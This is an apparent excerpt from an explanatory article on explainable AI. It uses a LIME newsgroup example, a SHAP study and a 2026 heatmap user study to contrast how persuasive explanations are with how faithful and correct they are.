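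A persuasive explanation can also be unfaithful, because readers usually see the explanation but not the model's calculation. For the newsgroup classifier, an invented list of only religious words would probably have seemed more sensible than LIME's list, which included "Posting" and "Host", but it would have hidden the classifier's reliance on such irrelevant words. Conversely, passing a technical test doesn't make an explanation clear. In the SHAP study, explanations with better scores on common measures, including deletion tests, did not get higher ratings for clarity or confidence.

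### Correct explanations that people misread

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controlled how correct the explanations were. Its 200 participants saw wavy curves that a supposed AI had sorted into two classes. There was no real model. The class depended on whether a short stretch of the curve contained an added peak or an added valley, and a heatmap highlighted all or part of that stretch. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more curves and described the rule in their own words. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

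| Share of the highlighted area that was correct | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants were significantly less accurate when the heatmaps were 70 or 55 percent correct than when they were fully correct, but the comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. Even with fully correct heatmaps, some participants stayed close to chance while others did very well, and most couldn't name the pattern. Some predicted the classes accurately but described the wrong rule.

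The experiment used heatmaps that showed people where to look rather than lists of coefficients, so its numbers may not carry over to linear explanations. But it does show why a user study can't replace a test of faithfulness. People can do badly with a correct explanation, as the first group did, or do well with one that is partly wrong. People with 85 percent correct heatmaps named the right pattern about as often as people with perfect ones.

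Participants' ratings of how well they understood the explanations tracked how accurately they predicted the classes when the heatmaps were fully correct, but not when the heatmaps were partly wrong.
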